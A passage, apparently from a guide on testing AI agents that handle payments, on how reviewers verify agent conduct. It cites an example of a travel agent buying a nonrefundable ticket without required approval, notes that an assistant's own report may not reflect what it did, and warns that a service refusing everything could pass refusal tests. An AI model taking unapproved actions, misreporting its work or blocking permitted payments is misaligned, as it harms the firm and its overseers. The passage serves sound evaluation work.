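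A correct final result can also hide a violation. Wang and colleagues constructed an example in which two runs of a travel agent end with the same itinerary at the same price, but in one the agent bought a nonrefundable ticket without the required approval. For the caterer, the reviewer should compare the approval record with the payment service's log and the test bank's record. The assistant's own report is not enough, as the immunization case showed.

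Every test of a refusal needs a matching case that should succeed. If the service refuses a payment after someone changes the bank details, the reviewer should also correct the caterer's phone number and confirm that the payment either goes through or prompts the extra question the firm chose to accept. Otherwise, a service that refuses everything would pass most of the tests in the table.

Each case in the table changes only one thing, so the reviewer should add cases in which two changes coincide, such as permission being withdrawn while two helpers compete for the last payment. The firm should rerun the tests after any update to the model, the monitor or a tool.
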